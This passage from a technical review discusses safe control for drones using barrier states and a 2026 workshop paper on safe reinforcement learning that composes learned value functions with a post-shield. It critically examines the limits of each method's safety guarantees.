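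The guarantee holds only if something keeps z bounded, and its proof assumes dynamics without noise. In a noisy system, the rate of change of 1/h normally has an extra term that depends on the size of the noise, and the paper's noisy version of the equation omits it. The omission makes no difference for a drone whose noise affects only speed and heading, because the distance to an obstacle depends only on position. If noise moves the drone directly, z no longer follows 1/h exactly, and the error is largest near the obstacle.

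In a team, each drone plans together with its neighbours but adds only its own barrier states. The researchers conjecture that this is enough, and they tested the method in two simulated scenarios. The larger problem still has the linear form that Todorov's rule needs, so tasks that share the same barrier states could be combined. Adding a new obstacle would change the state, so every component would have to be solved again.

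### Switching to a learned safe policy

Barrier states need known dynamics, but Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall, in the 2026 workshop paper *Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition*, learn both parts from experience in a simulator. They train two value functions for each target region. One is for going directly to the target, and the other adds a penalty for entering other labelled regions or leaving the region where the agent should stay. The method uses no entropy bonus and combines the values of several targets by taking the maximum for "or" and the sum for "and".

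The combined policy follows the direct values and queries the environment to check whether the next step would break the constraint. If it would, the policy switches to the safe values until the danger has passed. This is a post-shield in which the simulator supplies the mask and a learned value function supplies the replacement action.

In a grid of nine rooms, the robot had to reach the top right room without entering the top left one. The combined policy took 28 steps, compared with 30 for the safe values alone and 25 for the shortest solution. For longer tasks, the method translates a logical formula into an automaton and searches for the shortest sequence of regions that satisfies the formula, so it can handle new sequences without further training.

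According to the abstract, the method ensures that the system never violates a safety rule, but the paper's analysis shows this only for cases where the learned safe policy is safe and has no dead ends or loops. The method also needs deterministic transitions and an environment that doesn't change after training. Chen and colleagues note that switching only at the last moment can cause unnecessary detours, and suggest including expected violations in the value updates. In a system with momentum, a last-moment switch could also come too late, and switching earlier would require the kind of model that a shield needs.
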